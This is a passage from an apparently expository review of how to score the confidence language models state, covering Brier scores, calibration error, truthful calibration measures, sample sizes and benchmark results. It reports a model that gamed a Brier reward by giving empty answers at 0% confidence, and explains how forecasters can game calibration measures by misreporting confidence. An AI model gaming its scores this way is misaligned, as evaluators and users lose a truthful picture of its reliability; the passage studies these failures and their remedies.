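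Forecasting researchers also adjust scores for the difficulty of each question. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) takes a system's Brier score on a question and subtracts the average score of all the systems that answered it, so a negative result is better than average. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), ForecastBench, a leaderboard for forecasting systems, used a similar adjustment until March 2026, subtracting an estimate of each question's difficulty and adding back the average difficulty. It now converts the adjusted average to an index by taking the square root, subtracting it from 1 and multiplying by 100, so a score of 0.25 becomes 50.

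Subtracting the average makes sense when everybody forecasts the same event, but less sense when advisers rate their own answers. If every model gets an obscure question wrong and reports 5% confidence, their average Brier score is 0.0025, and the adjustment would treat the question as very easy.

### Scoring an admission of ignorance

Suppose B had said "I don't know" to the 50 questions it answered at 60%. If the evaluator excludes unanswered questions, B's score improves from 0.165 to 0.09, although B knows no more than before. If the evaluator counts each one as a 50% answer, the score gets slightly worse, at 0.17. Whether the cautious version of B ranks above the one that answers everything therefore depends on how the evaluator treats unanswered questions.

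Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that leaving skipped questions out of the average rewards forecasters for skipping. A forecaster whose average score is *p*(1 − *p*) should skip any question whose true probability lies between *p* and 1 − *p*, even if they know that probability exactly. B's average is 0.165, so it should skip questions with true probabilities between about 21% and 79%. Any forecast between 41% and 59% would make its average worse whatever the outcome.

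Scoring forecasters relative to the group still gives them a reason to skip some questions. If the group gives an event a 5% chance and one forecaster knows it won't happen, a forecast of 0% beats the group's Brier score by only 0.0025. Answering therefore lowers the average advantage of a forecaster who usually wins by more. Adding up the advantages instead of averaging them solves this, but Sempere and Lawsen show that forecasters can then gain by copying the group's average on questions they know nothing about.

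ffrench-Constant and colleagues used questions with four options and treated a refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence. They reasoned that leaving refusals out would flatter models that refuse hard questions. Their rule can be generous too. A random answer at 25% has an expected score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that, so they would have scored better by refusing every question. On questions that asked for a particular word from a book, most refusals were about copyright rather than ignorance.

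### The wrong answer at 0% confidence

A blind guess whose stated confidence equals its chance of being right has an expected Brier score of 0.25 on a question with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.09 with ten. On an open question, the expected score can be close to zero. Lower scores are better, so these guesses score better as they become less likely to be right.

An adviser can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence, as in "The capital of Australia is Paris, 0% sure". An adviser that answers "Canberra" and honestly states 60% confidence has a worse expected score of 0.24. This is consistent with the proof that the Brier score is proper, because both advisers state their true confidence in their answers and the proof doesn't cover the choice of answer. Brier's forecasters had no such choice, because the question was always whether it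 would rain.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model for accuracy, then trained it further with the Brier score as the only reward. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers at 0% confidence, which gave it a perfect Brier score with zero accuracy.

Their repair is to add a point for being right, which makes the reward *z* − (*c* − *z*)². The added point doesn't depend on *c*, so honesty is still the best policy. For an honest adviser whose answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

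*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

This rises with *p*, so the adviser now scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right. "Canberra, 60%" scores 0.36 on average, compared with 0 for "Paris, 0%".

The repair doesn't work with every proper score. Let *S*(*c*, *z*) be the score, with lower values better, and let λ be the bonus for a right answer. An honest adviser's expected reward is

*W*(*p*) = λ*p* − [*p* *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *p*) *S*(*p*, 0)]

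To reward better answers, *W* must never fall as *p* rises. Its slope is

*W*′(*p*) = λ − [*S*(*p*, 1) − *S*(*p*, 0)]

A higher *p* also changes the confidence that the adviser states, but those terms cancel, because under a proper score the honest figure is already the best one. The condition is therefore

*S*(*p*, 1) − *S*(*p*, 0) ≤ λ for every *p*

The left side is how much worse the calibration score is for a right answer than for a wrong one at the same confidence. For example, an adviser who says 10% and is right scores worse than one who says 10% and is wrong. The bonus has to make up for this difference, or the adviser has no reason to try to get unlikely answers right.

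For the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2*p*, which is at most 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. With a bonus of only 0.5, an honest answer at 40% would score −0.04 on average, and the adviser would do better with "Paris, 0%". For the logarithmic score, the difference is ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), which grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so no finite bonus is enough. With a bonus of 1, an adviser less than about 65% sure of its best answer would score better on average by giving an answer it knew was wrong. A larger bonus lowers this threshold, but never to zero.

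Damani and colleagues tested both versions. In a guessing game designed to leave the model very unsure, training with the logarithmic version produced an invalid answer at 0% confidence almost every time. Accuracy fell to zero, compared with 34.4% for the Brier version. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the model didn't fail this way, and accuracy was 59.5% with the logarithmic version and 62.1% with the Brier version. So breaking the condition removes the guarantee, but a model may not learn to give such invalid answers in practice.

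The combined reward reduced accuracy only slightly. A model trained only for correctness answered 63.0% of HotpotQA questions correctly, but its Brier score was 0.37, about what it would get by claiming 100% confidence every time. The combined reward lowered the score to 0.21. Always stating the overall accuracy would have scored about 0.235, so roughly 0.14 of the 0.16 improvement came from better calibration and the rest from resolution.

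Damani and colleagues also tried a threshold reward, with half a point for abstaining. It gave the same accuracy as the combined reward but a Brier score of 0.32, which they attributed partly to the threshold.

Another way to close the loophole is to train only the confidence figure. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) let the model answer first, then apply a version of the Brier score to the probabilities it gives each possible figure from 0 to 100. They prove that the model scores best by putting all its probability on the figure closest to its true chance of being right. If that chance is 0.667, the best output is "67%". The model can't improve its score by giving a worse answer, because the answer is already fixed when the score applies.

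The combined reward also removes B's incentive to skip hard questions. If saying "I don't know" earns nothing, B gets 58.5 points for answering all 100 questions and 40.5 for answering only the 50 it is most confident about. A gets 31.5. But even an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns slightly more on average than saying "I don't know". This makes the reward unsuitable when a wrong answer could do serious harm, unless the evaluator also weights errors by the harm they could do.

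## Calibration curves, calibration error and the number of outcomes needed

To check whether advice given with 90% confidence is right about 90% of the time, an evaluator has to compare confidence with accuracy at each confidence level. A good Brier score doesn't show this, because the score also improves with resolution.

### Drawing the curve and computing the error

The usual tool is a calibration curve, or reliability diagram. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) explains how to draw one. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and plots the share of correct answers in each bin against the average confidence. Bins can each cover the same range of confidence (equal width) or hold the same number of answers (equal size). A calibrated adviser's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident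 adviser's lie below it.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that some pundits' forecasts came true far less often than their stated probabilities implied. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes his summary of ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave probabilities of 65% to good outcomes that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bad outcomes that happened 12% of the time.

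The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number. If bin *k* holds *n*ₖ of the *N* answers, with average confidence *c*ₖ and a share *o*ₖ right, then

ECE = sum over all bins of (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |*o*ₖ − *c*ₖ|

In the invented example, Adviser A's ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. Adviser B's accuracy matched its confidence at both levels, so its ECE is 0. ECE is easy to read but doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so an adviser who was underconfident by 20 points would get the same result as A.

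A could bring its ECE to zero by attaching "70%" to every answer, with no gain in discrimination. When Wang and colleagues trained a small open model with a reward for calibration, its ECE also fell but its discrimination didn't improve.

### How bins change the result

Suppose an adviser gives 50 answers at 82% confidence, of which 46 are right (92%), and 50 at 88%, of which 39 are right (78%). With bins ten points wide, all 100 answers fall into the same bin, and the two groups' calibration errors cancel out. Average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is 0. With bins five points wide, each group has its own bin and a gap of 10 points between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is 0.10.

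ECE can also jump when the stated figures barely change, as *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) points out. An adviser that gives 100 answers at 50% confidence and gets half of them right has an ECE of 0. If it had stated 51% for the right answers and 49% for the wrong ones, its ECE would be 0.49 with a separate bin for each figure. Each figure would have moved by only one percentage point, and the new figures would separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

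These faults may matter less in practice than in theory. In initial experiments on image classifiers, *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram et al., 2024) found that binned ECE and a smoothed version closely tracked each other. The problem of choosing bins also largely disappears when an adviser uses only a few round figures, because each can have its own bin.

### False error in small samples

Even a perfectly calibrated adviser will usually have an ECE above zero, because of chance. If it gives ten answers at 90% confidence, each with a true 90% chance of being right, it will get exactly nine right only 39% of the time. It will get all ten right 35% of the time, which looks like underconfidence, and eight or fewer right 26% of the time, which looks like overconfidence. ECE uses the absolute size of each gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, so gaps in either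 direction raise it. In this example, the average size of the gap is 7.0 percentage points with ten answers, 3.3 with 50, 2.4 with 100 and 0.8 with 1,000.

Adviser B's ECE of exactly 0 is therefore a simplification made for the example. For a real adviser with the same true accuracy, ECE measured on 100 answers would average about 4.4 points.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 answers and 15 equal-width bins each time. Estimates of expected calibration error (ECE) were systematically large, although the true error was zero. Across their simulations, this bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. The bias can lead developers to choose the wrong correction for a model's confidence. When the researchers chose a correction for each of ten real models, using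 first ECE and then a more careful estimate, the two choices matched for only three models.

Their own version of ECE agreed for seven. It uses equal-size bins and adds bins until accuracy stops rising steadily from one to the next. This assumes that true accuracy never falls as confidence rises. The assumption is reasonable for the classifiers they studied, but the method would hide the fault of an adviser who was right more often when stating 60% confidence than when stating 90%.

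Another remedy is to estimate how much of the squared gap is due to luck and subtract it. With *n* answers in a bin and a true accuracy of *p*, luck adds *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* to the expected squared gap. The evaluator can estimate this amount as *o*(1 − *o*) / (*n* − 1), where *o* is the share of right answers. For Adviser A, the estimate is 0.7 × 0.3 / 69 = 0.003, which reduces the squared gap from 0.040 to 0.037. This leaves a gap of about 19 points, so luck isn't a plausible explanation for it.

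An evaluator with more answers can split them into two sets, using the first to determine whether the adviser is over- or underconfident at each confidence level and the second to measure by how much. Random variation in the first set then doesn't inflate the gap measured in the second. *V-ECE* (2026) develops this kind of estimate and shows that measuring the size of the gap requires only the correct direction from the first set. A wrong direction can make the estimate too low on average, but never too high.

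### Smooth ECE

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace the bins with a weighted average. For each answer, the evaluator takes the outcome (1 or 0) minus the stated confidence. The evaluator then averages these differences at every point on the confidence scale, giving less weight to answers whose stated confidence is further from that point. Smooth ECE is the average absolute value of these weighted averages.

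The averaging width matters for the same reason as bin width, but the evaluator doesn't have to choose it. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that the method uses the width that equals the resulting smooth ECE, which a computer can find with a quick search. In the example with 82% and 88%, where ECE was either 0 or 0.10, smooth ECE is about 0.05. In the example with 49% and 51%, it is about 0.06 instead of 0.49.

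Smoothing doesn't remove the effect of luck. If all ten answers have the same stated confidence, there is nothing to smooth, and a calibrated adviser still has an expected error of 7 points. An adviser that always states its average accuracy still has an error of 0.

### Passing the test without knowing anything

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be almost perfectly calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. Passing a calibration test therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster knows anything about the weather.

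The forecaster has to choose some forecasts at random. Otherwise an opponent who could predict the forecasts could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry whenever it was 50% or more. Every forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 percentage points. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) gives an example in which the forecaster announces 30% or 60% with equal probability, so the opponent can't know which it will be before the draw.

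The proof treats forecasting as a game against Nature:

1. Suppose Nature had to announce its strategy in advance, including the odds it would use.
2. The forecaster could then work out the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest figure on a fixed list, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. Over many days, these forecasts would be calibrated to within about the rounding error.
3. The minimax theorem of game theory applies to games in which one player's loss is the other's gain. It implies that the forecaster has some random strategy that does just as well without the announcement.

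The theorem assumes that the forecaster makes a long series of forecasts and learns each outcome before making the next forecast. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the setting as one where Nature, which chooses the outcomes, may see everything the forecaster does except the random draw. A language model that answers each question in a separate conversation never learns the outcomes, so it can't use this strategy.

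A forecaster can pass in this way without any skill at telling wet days from dry ones. Foster and Hart (2023) note that if it rains every other day, a forecaster who alternates correctly between 100% and 0% is calibrated, but so is one who always says 50%. The first has a Brier score of 0 and the second a score of 0.25. Calibration is still useful to people who use the forecasts. Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that someone who always takes the best action for a calibrated forecast couldn't have done better in the long run by responding to the same forecasts differently.

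Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by the economist Alvaro Sandroni about tests that end after a fixed number of forecasts and almost always pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. An ignorant forecaster who randomises can pass any such test with the same probability, so a cleverer test of this kind won't solve the problem. The theorem covers one forecaster who knows the test, and it puts no limit on how outcomes arise or how much computing the forecaster can do. Changing these conditions can help. For example, an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing a test that compares several forecasters and checks whether each is calibrated on the occasions when the others made a given forecast.

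### Measures that reward honest reports

An adviser that knows the true probabilities can also have a reason to misstate them. Suppose it answers 100 questions, 50 with a 90% chance of being right and 50 with a 60% chance. If it reports these probabilities honestly, its expected ECE is about 4.4 points. If it says "75%" every time, its expected ECE is about 3.2 points, because all the answers fall in one bin and more of the chance variation cancels out. Honest reporting makes the adviser look less well calibrated, even though the honest figures are correct and more useful.

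Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, show that this affects all the calibration measures known before theirs. Replacing every stated figure with the average figure never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes. They propose a measure that is truthful, meaning that an honest report always has the lowest expected error. To compute it, the evaluator

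- picks a cut-off between 0 and 1 and divides the answers into those with confidence below it and the rest
- adds up the stated confidence in each group, subtracts the number of right answers and squares the result
- adds the two squares and divides by the square of the total number of answers
- averages the result over all possible cut-offs.

Adviser A's stated confidence across its 70 answers adds up to 63, but 49 of them were right. All the answers fall in the same group wherever the cut-off is, so the adviser's error is (63 − 49)² / 70² = 0.04.

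The measure is truthful because its expected value has two parts. The first compares the stated figures with the true probabilities and is zero for an honest adviser. The second comes from chance, and the stated figures don't affect it. In the example with 100 questions, honest figures and a constant "75%" both have an expected error of 0.00165. The measure doesn't reward hiding information, but it gives little reward for revealing it, so an evaluator still needs the Brier score or a measure of discrimination.

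This proof assumes that outcomes are independent and that the adviser states every figure before learning any outcome. If outcomes arrive one at a time, an adviser can use later forecasts to offset earlier bad luck. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, give an example with questions in groups of three. The first is a coin toss, the second is certain to come out 0 and the third is certain to come out 1. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. A strategic one gives the same forecasts, except that it says 50% for whichever later question has the opposite outcome to the toss. Exactly half of its 50% forecasts come true, so its ECE is 0. Over 100 such groups, the honest forecaster has an expected ECE of about 1.3 points. The honest forecaster still has the better Brier score, 0.083 against 0.167, where lower is better.

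Haghtalab and colleagues propose averaging a smoothed calibration error over random subsets of the questions. A forecaster then can't offset bad luck as precisely by misreporting its confidence, because it doesn't know which questions will be counted together. They prove that an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest that any strategy could achieve, so a dishonest forecaster could still achieve a lower error. The theorem allows outcomes to depend on each other, but assumes that the forecaster knows the true chance of each outcome given the earlier ones.

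*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that when outcomes arrive one at a time, any measure that reliably separates calibrated forecasts from miscalibrated ones will sometimes reward a false report, even if the outcomes are independent. In the paper's simplest example, a series of fair coin tosses happens to give only zeros, and every later outcome is certain to be 1. A forecaster who keeps saying 50% will end up looking calibrated, while an honest one who switches to 100% will not.

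Such runs are rare, so the gain can be tiny. Gokul and colleagues subtract an allowance for luck from the measured error and add a small multiple of the Brier score. A dishonest forecaster's possible advantage then shrinks almost exponentially with the number of questions. A simpler option, where possible, is to collect every confidence figure before revealing any outcome.

### How many answers are needed

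Suppose an adviser states confidence *c*, but its answers at that level are really right with probability *p*. The evaluator wants a test that wrongly accuses a calibrated adviser only 5% of the time and detects the real discrepancy 80% of the time. With a two-sided test and the normal approximation, the number of answers needed is

*n* = [(1.96 × √(*c*(1 − *c*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*c* − *p*)]²

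For a stated 90% and a true 80%, this is [(1.96 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.4) / 0.1]², or 86 answers, rounded up. The approximation is less reliable when errors are rare, so the table also gives the smallest number that meets both requirements under the exact binomial distribution. The last two columns use this exact number.

| Stated | True | Answers (approximate formula) | Answers (exact) | Errors expected if calibrated | Errors expected in fact |
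|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 86 | 94 | 9.4 | 18.8 |
| 99% | 97% | 287 | 340 | 3.4 | 10.2 |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | about 2,900 | about 3,400 | 3.4 | 10.2 |

The last two rows both require about ten errors, and collecting them takes ten times as many answers when errors are ten times rarer. Smaller discrepancies also take more answers to detect. Distinguishing a true accuracy of 85% from a stated confidence of 90% takes 316 answers by the approximate formula, nearly four times as many as for a true accuracy of 80%. A gap as large as Adviser A's takes only about 24.

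These totals are for one level of confidence. The 200 questions that ffrench-Constant and colleagues used are enough to detect a 10-point gap at 90% confidence if about half the answers are given at that level. But even if a model gave all 200 answers at 99%, an exact test would detect a true accuracy of 97% only about 56% of the time. Asking the same questions three times, as they did, doesn't give 600 independent answers. Better measures also need many answers. Hartline and colleagues show that the smallest miscalibration their measure can reliably detect shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, and that no method can improve on that rate by more than a constant factor.

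High-stakes advice depends on very high levels of confidence, which are the hardest to test. If a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, advice is worth following only when it is more than 99% likely to be right. An adviser who says "99.5%" but is right 97% of the time would therefore do more harm than good on average. This adviser makes six times as many mistakes as claimed, whereas an error of this size at 60% confidence would rarely change a decision.

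Even if an adviser makes no mistakes, an evaluator needs about 3,000 answers to be 95% confident that the adviser's error rate is no higher than 0.1%. A doctor who made one judgement a day at 99.9% confidence would take more than nine years to produce the 3,400 outcomes in the table.

A language model could answer 3,400 questions much faster, but the answer key would need to be almost free of errors. If 0.2% of the key's answers were wrong, a model that is perfectly calibrated at 99.9% confidence would appear to be right only 99.7% of the time, the same gap the test is meant to detect.

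## Scoring the confidence that language models state

To test the confidence that a language model states, an evaluator asks it a set of questions, requesting an answer and a probability that the answer is correct. The evaluator then grades the answers against a key and computes a measure such as the Brier score or calibration error. The result can depend heavily on how the evaluator asks for the probability and which questions they choose.

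### Asking and grading

ConfidenceBench, the benchmark by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, uses the simplest form of the procedure. The model must answer each four-option question with a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100 for its confidence. The prompt defines 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess. A program then compares the letter with the answer key.

Open questions need a judge to decide whether each answer is correct. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, had GPT-4o decide whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. To keep the grade separate from the confidence, they told it to ignore expressions of doubt, so "I think it's Jupiter" counted as the same answer as "Jupiter". Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had both a model and people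 grade 336 trivia answers, and the grades agreed on 97% of them. That agreement is high enough for most purposes, but not for testing confidence as high as 99%.

### How the request changes the number

Xia and colleagues used seven prompts to ask nine models for their confidence on 4,000 factual questions from four public datasets. Three prompts asked for a probability, on scales of 0 to 1, 0 to 100% and 0 to 10. Two replaced the word "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty". The last two asked the model to pick one of 13 phrases, such as "highly likely", from a plain list or a lettered one. The researchers then converted every reply to a scale from 0 to 1.

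On average, the seven confidence figures for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The spread was 5.5 points for GPT-4o and 25 points for OLMo-7B, a small open model. Random numbers would have given 27 points. Even GPT-4o's confidence in one answer about a children's television series ranged from 5% to 95%, depending on the prompt.

Changing the scale or the noun generally mattered less than switching from numbers to phrases. Small models had particular trouble with the lettered list. The comparison between nouns may also reflect a change in scale, because the appendix prints the "certainty" prompt with a scale of 0 to 10 and the "confidence" prompt with a scale of 0 to 1.

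An evaluator can ask for the confidence in the same reply as the answer or in a later turn. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was better calibrated when it gave both in the same reply. Its calibration error on school-level science questions was 0.234, compared with 0.340 when they asked afterwards. Asking for several candidate answers, each with a probability, reduced the error further, to 0.132 with two candidates and 0.065 with four. Tian and colleagues took this idea from psychology, where people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. But asking for candidates barely improved the model's ability to identify its wrong answers, so it mostly improved the overall level of confidence.

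Those models are long out of date, and the best timing may differ for newer ones. It seems wise to ask for confidence after the model has worked out an answer, since *Beyond Calibration* found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on mathematics problems was uninformative when requested beforehand. Predictions about a whole task can also be wrong. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes research in which people and four language models predicted how well they would do at tasks such as trivia and forecasting football results, and both tended to be overconfident.

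*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) warns of overconfidence, especially when the prompt casts the model as an expert, as a company's advice service might well do. An evaluator should therefore test the prompt that customers will use and report how much the score varies across a few rewordings.

### Whether the confidence belongs to the answer

A model's stated confidence should change when its answer changes. Xia and colleagues tested this by having each model answer the same question several times, grouping the answers by meaning, and comparing the stated confidence within and between groups.

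Stated confidence hardly changed when a model reworded the same answer, as it should, but it also hardly changed when the model gave a different answer. Asked about the genre of *Amen*, an American sitcom, the model Mistral gave answers that included "drama", "rock" and "reggae", each with a stated confidence of 85% or 95%. On a measure of how much confidence responds to a change of meaning, stated confidence averaged 0.065, lower than the 0.091 for random numbers.

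A language model's stated confidence may reflect how hard the question is rather than whether its answer is right. Calibration tests can miss this, as Xia and colleagues showed in a simulation of 100,000 questions of varying difficulty. An estimator based only on each question's difficulty had a calibration error of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and a discrimination of 0.83. It could help a user see which questions to be careful about, but not choose between two answers to the same question.

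These checks only require a judge of whether two answers mean the same thing, so an evaluator can use them without an answer key or known outcomes. They can expose bad confidence figures, but a model can pass them and still be poorly calibrated. For example, a model that states 95% confidence in everything will give the same figure when the wording changes, and one that is more confident in its wrong answers than its right ones still varies its confidence with meaning.

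### Turning words into probabilities

Like Tian and colleagues, Xia and colleagues converted phrases into probabilities using values from a survey of how people read them. "Almost no chance" became 2%, "about even" 50%, "likely" and "probably" both 70%, "highly likely" 90% and "almost certain" 95%. Because these values are fixed, a model that is right every time it says "almost certain" appears underconfident by 5 points, and it cannot express the difference between 95% and 99.9%.

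The evaluator can instead replace each confidence phrase with the share of answers using it that were right, but this partly builds good calibration into the conversion. The evaluator therefore has to fit the values on one set of questions and test them on another. Even then, the score reflects both the phrase and a correction that an ordinary reader doesn't have.

A fixed table can't convert every free-form hedge into a probability. Li and colleagues asked a small Llama model to express its uncertainty while answering, then had GPT-4o estimate the confidence its replies implied. Across five sets of questions, the untrained model's calibration error was 0.191 with this method and 0.277 when it stated a percentage. Its prose therefore appeared better calibrated than its percentages, though the figures also depend on how GPT-4o interprets phrases like "fairly certain".

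An evaluator who only wants to measure discrimination does not need to convert words into percentages, only to know that "high" means more than "medium" and "medium" more than "low". Li and colleagues took this approach when they tested confidence stated in those three words, because nobody had defined what percentages the words stood for.

### Token probabilities and repeated samples

An evaluator can also estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The evaluator can combine the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, or show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true". Xia and colleagues compared both methods with stated confidence and with a small model that they trained on verified outcomes to predict whether an answer was right. The table gives averages over the nine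 models.

| Source of the confidence figure | Calibration error | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.384 | 0.382 | 0.629 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.280 | 0.287 | 0.729 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.256 | 0.276 | 0.774 |
| Separate trained model | 0.117 | 0.211 | 0.754 |
| Random numbers | 0.262 | 0.337 | 0.489 |

Averaged across models, stated confidence had a worse Brier score than random numbers. The models tended to claim high confidence on questions they often got wrong, whereas random numbers average 50% and so avoid the largest penalties. Stated confidence still carried some information, because it partly distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. Brier scores also varied widely between models, with GPT-4o at 0.262, much better than random numbers, and several Qwen and OLMo models above 0.4.

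In a smaller experiment, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of them, and its stated confidence scored 0.554 for discrimination between correct and incorrect answers. A measure based on first-token probabilities scored 0.701, and simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity scored up to 0.837. The model therefore contained information about its mistakes that its stated confidence did not reflect.

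Users of commercial models often can't see token probabilities, but they can ask the same question several times. If nine of ten replies agree, the estimated confidence is 90%. Tian and colleagues used this method because several companies didn't provide token probabilities. They found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than "model probabilities", which they estimated from agreement among ten samples. They tested models available in 2023.

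A refinement called semantic entropy groups the repeated answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites work by Farquhar and colleagues in which semantic entropy's discrimination averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, which is better than most of the stated figures above but far from perfect. The paper also gives an example of a confidence signal that is well calibrated but discriminates imperfectly. To cut the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding the least certain answers, the model would have to discard more than half of its correct ones.

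Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Cacioli reports a discrimination of 0.999 for repeated sampling, but that figure appears to come from counting how many of the ten samples were correct. That count requires the answer key, so a user couldn't reproduce the figure by checking whether the samples agree.

### ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench, from July 2026, tests newer models than most of these studies do. Its 200 questions fall into four equal groups. One group describes physical situations, such as a marble in a mug with a hole in the bottom. Another requires precise calculation, and a third asks for a particular word in a well-known book. The "unknowable" group asks for facts such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each of the 15 models answered every question in three separate runs.

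The results below are for five of the eight models that never refused, and for a human volunteer. The last column shows the Brier score each would have got by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score for always stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
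| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The two leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, had equal Brier scores. Gemini got more answers right, but Opus's confidence figures improved on the constant forecast by 0.079, about twice as much as Gemini's. Opus also had a lower smooth calibration error, at 0.059 against 0.115. However, GPT-5 Standard's ordinary calibration error, 0.067, was marginally lower than Opus's, so the test doesn't establish which model is best calibrated.

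A model can score worse than random guessing and still state informative confidence. Claude Opus 4.1 was one of five models that scored worse than the 0.1875 expected from random guesses, but its score of 0.191 was better than the 0.220 it would have got by stating the same confidence every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also scored worse than guessing, but it mostly stated either about 25% or between 80% and 100%, and assuming it was right 55% of the time would have given a better score than using those figures.

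More reasoning didn't always help. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. The last two scores are too close to rank, since the standard deviation between runs was 0.006 at the standard setting and 0.010 at high effort.

The human comparison used one volunteer, who had internet access and exactly one minute per question. Two models scored better than this person by 0.002, which is well within the variation between runs, but the volunteer had the lowest calibration error in the study. These results can't show how language models compare with people in general.

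It is also unclear whether the published scores include refusals. The method counts each refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence, but the results table lists only the number of answers that weren't refusals. The difference could matter for GPT-5 Nano, which refused 18.7% of the time. If its score of 0.133 excludes refusals, including them at the expected score of 0.1875 each would raise it to about 0.143.

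The "unknowable" questions didn't work quite as intended. Models typically stated 25% confidence but guessed right far more often than one time in four, perhaps because the options contained clues. The volunteer got 28% right, close to chance. Under the Brier score, a right answer at 25% confidence adds a penalty of 0.5625, and a wrong one adds only 0.0625. A model that states 25% and is right 45% of the time would therefore have an expected score of 0.29, compared with 0.19 if its guesses were no better than chance. ffrench-Constant and colleagues correctly describe these models as underconfident, but the test gives them a worse score when clues improve their guesses without raising their stated confidence.

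The ranking also can't help readers choose among the newest models, because it doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon. Şenol and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.143 for the newer Claude 5 Sonnet, but most of their questions were ones that a model should decline, so that result isn't comparable with the ConfidenceBench scores.

### What readers infer from the text

All these tests score a number that most users never request. Steyvers and colleagues instead measured what people infer from an ordinary answer. Their 301 participants read explanations written by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the answers' actual accuracy and with the model's confidence, which they took from token probabilities and didn't show to participants.

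In a study by researchers at UC Irvine (2025), participants consistently overestimated how often language models were right. They also trusted longer explanations more, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

In a second experiment, the researchers wrote each explanation in three lengths and three degrees of certainty, opening with words like "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence followed the wording closely. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers were better at judging the model's accuracy and at telling right answers from wrong ones.

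The size of the overestimate may not carry over to everyday use. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, which left the models right only 50% to 63% of the time. Readers who expected a more typical mixture of questions would have guessed too high for that reason alone. The experiment still measures something that ordinary calibration tests leave out, which is how likely readers think an answer is to be correct. A model could state a perfectly calibrated 60% when asked for a number, but in normal conversation word the same answer so that readers take it to mean 95%. An evaluator can test for this by asking readers for a probability and scoring it in the same way as the model's.

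### Reasoning models and their favourite figures

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues studied confidence priors, the ranges of confidence figures that models tend to state before any training in calibration. They found that a few high values dominated in the small reasoning models they examined. The stated figures hardly reflected how hard a problem was, although models that reason before answering might be expected to notice difficulty.

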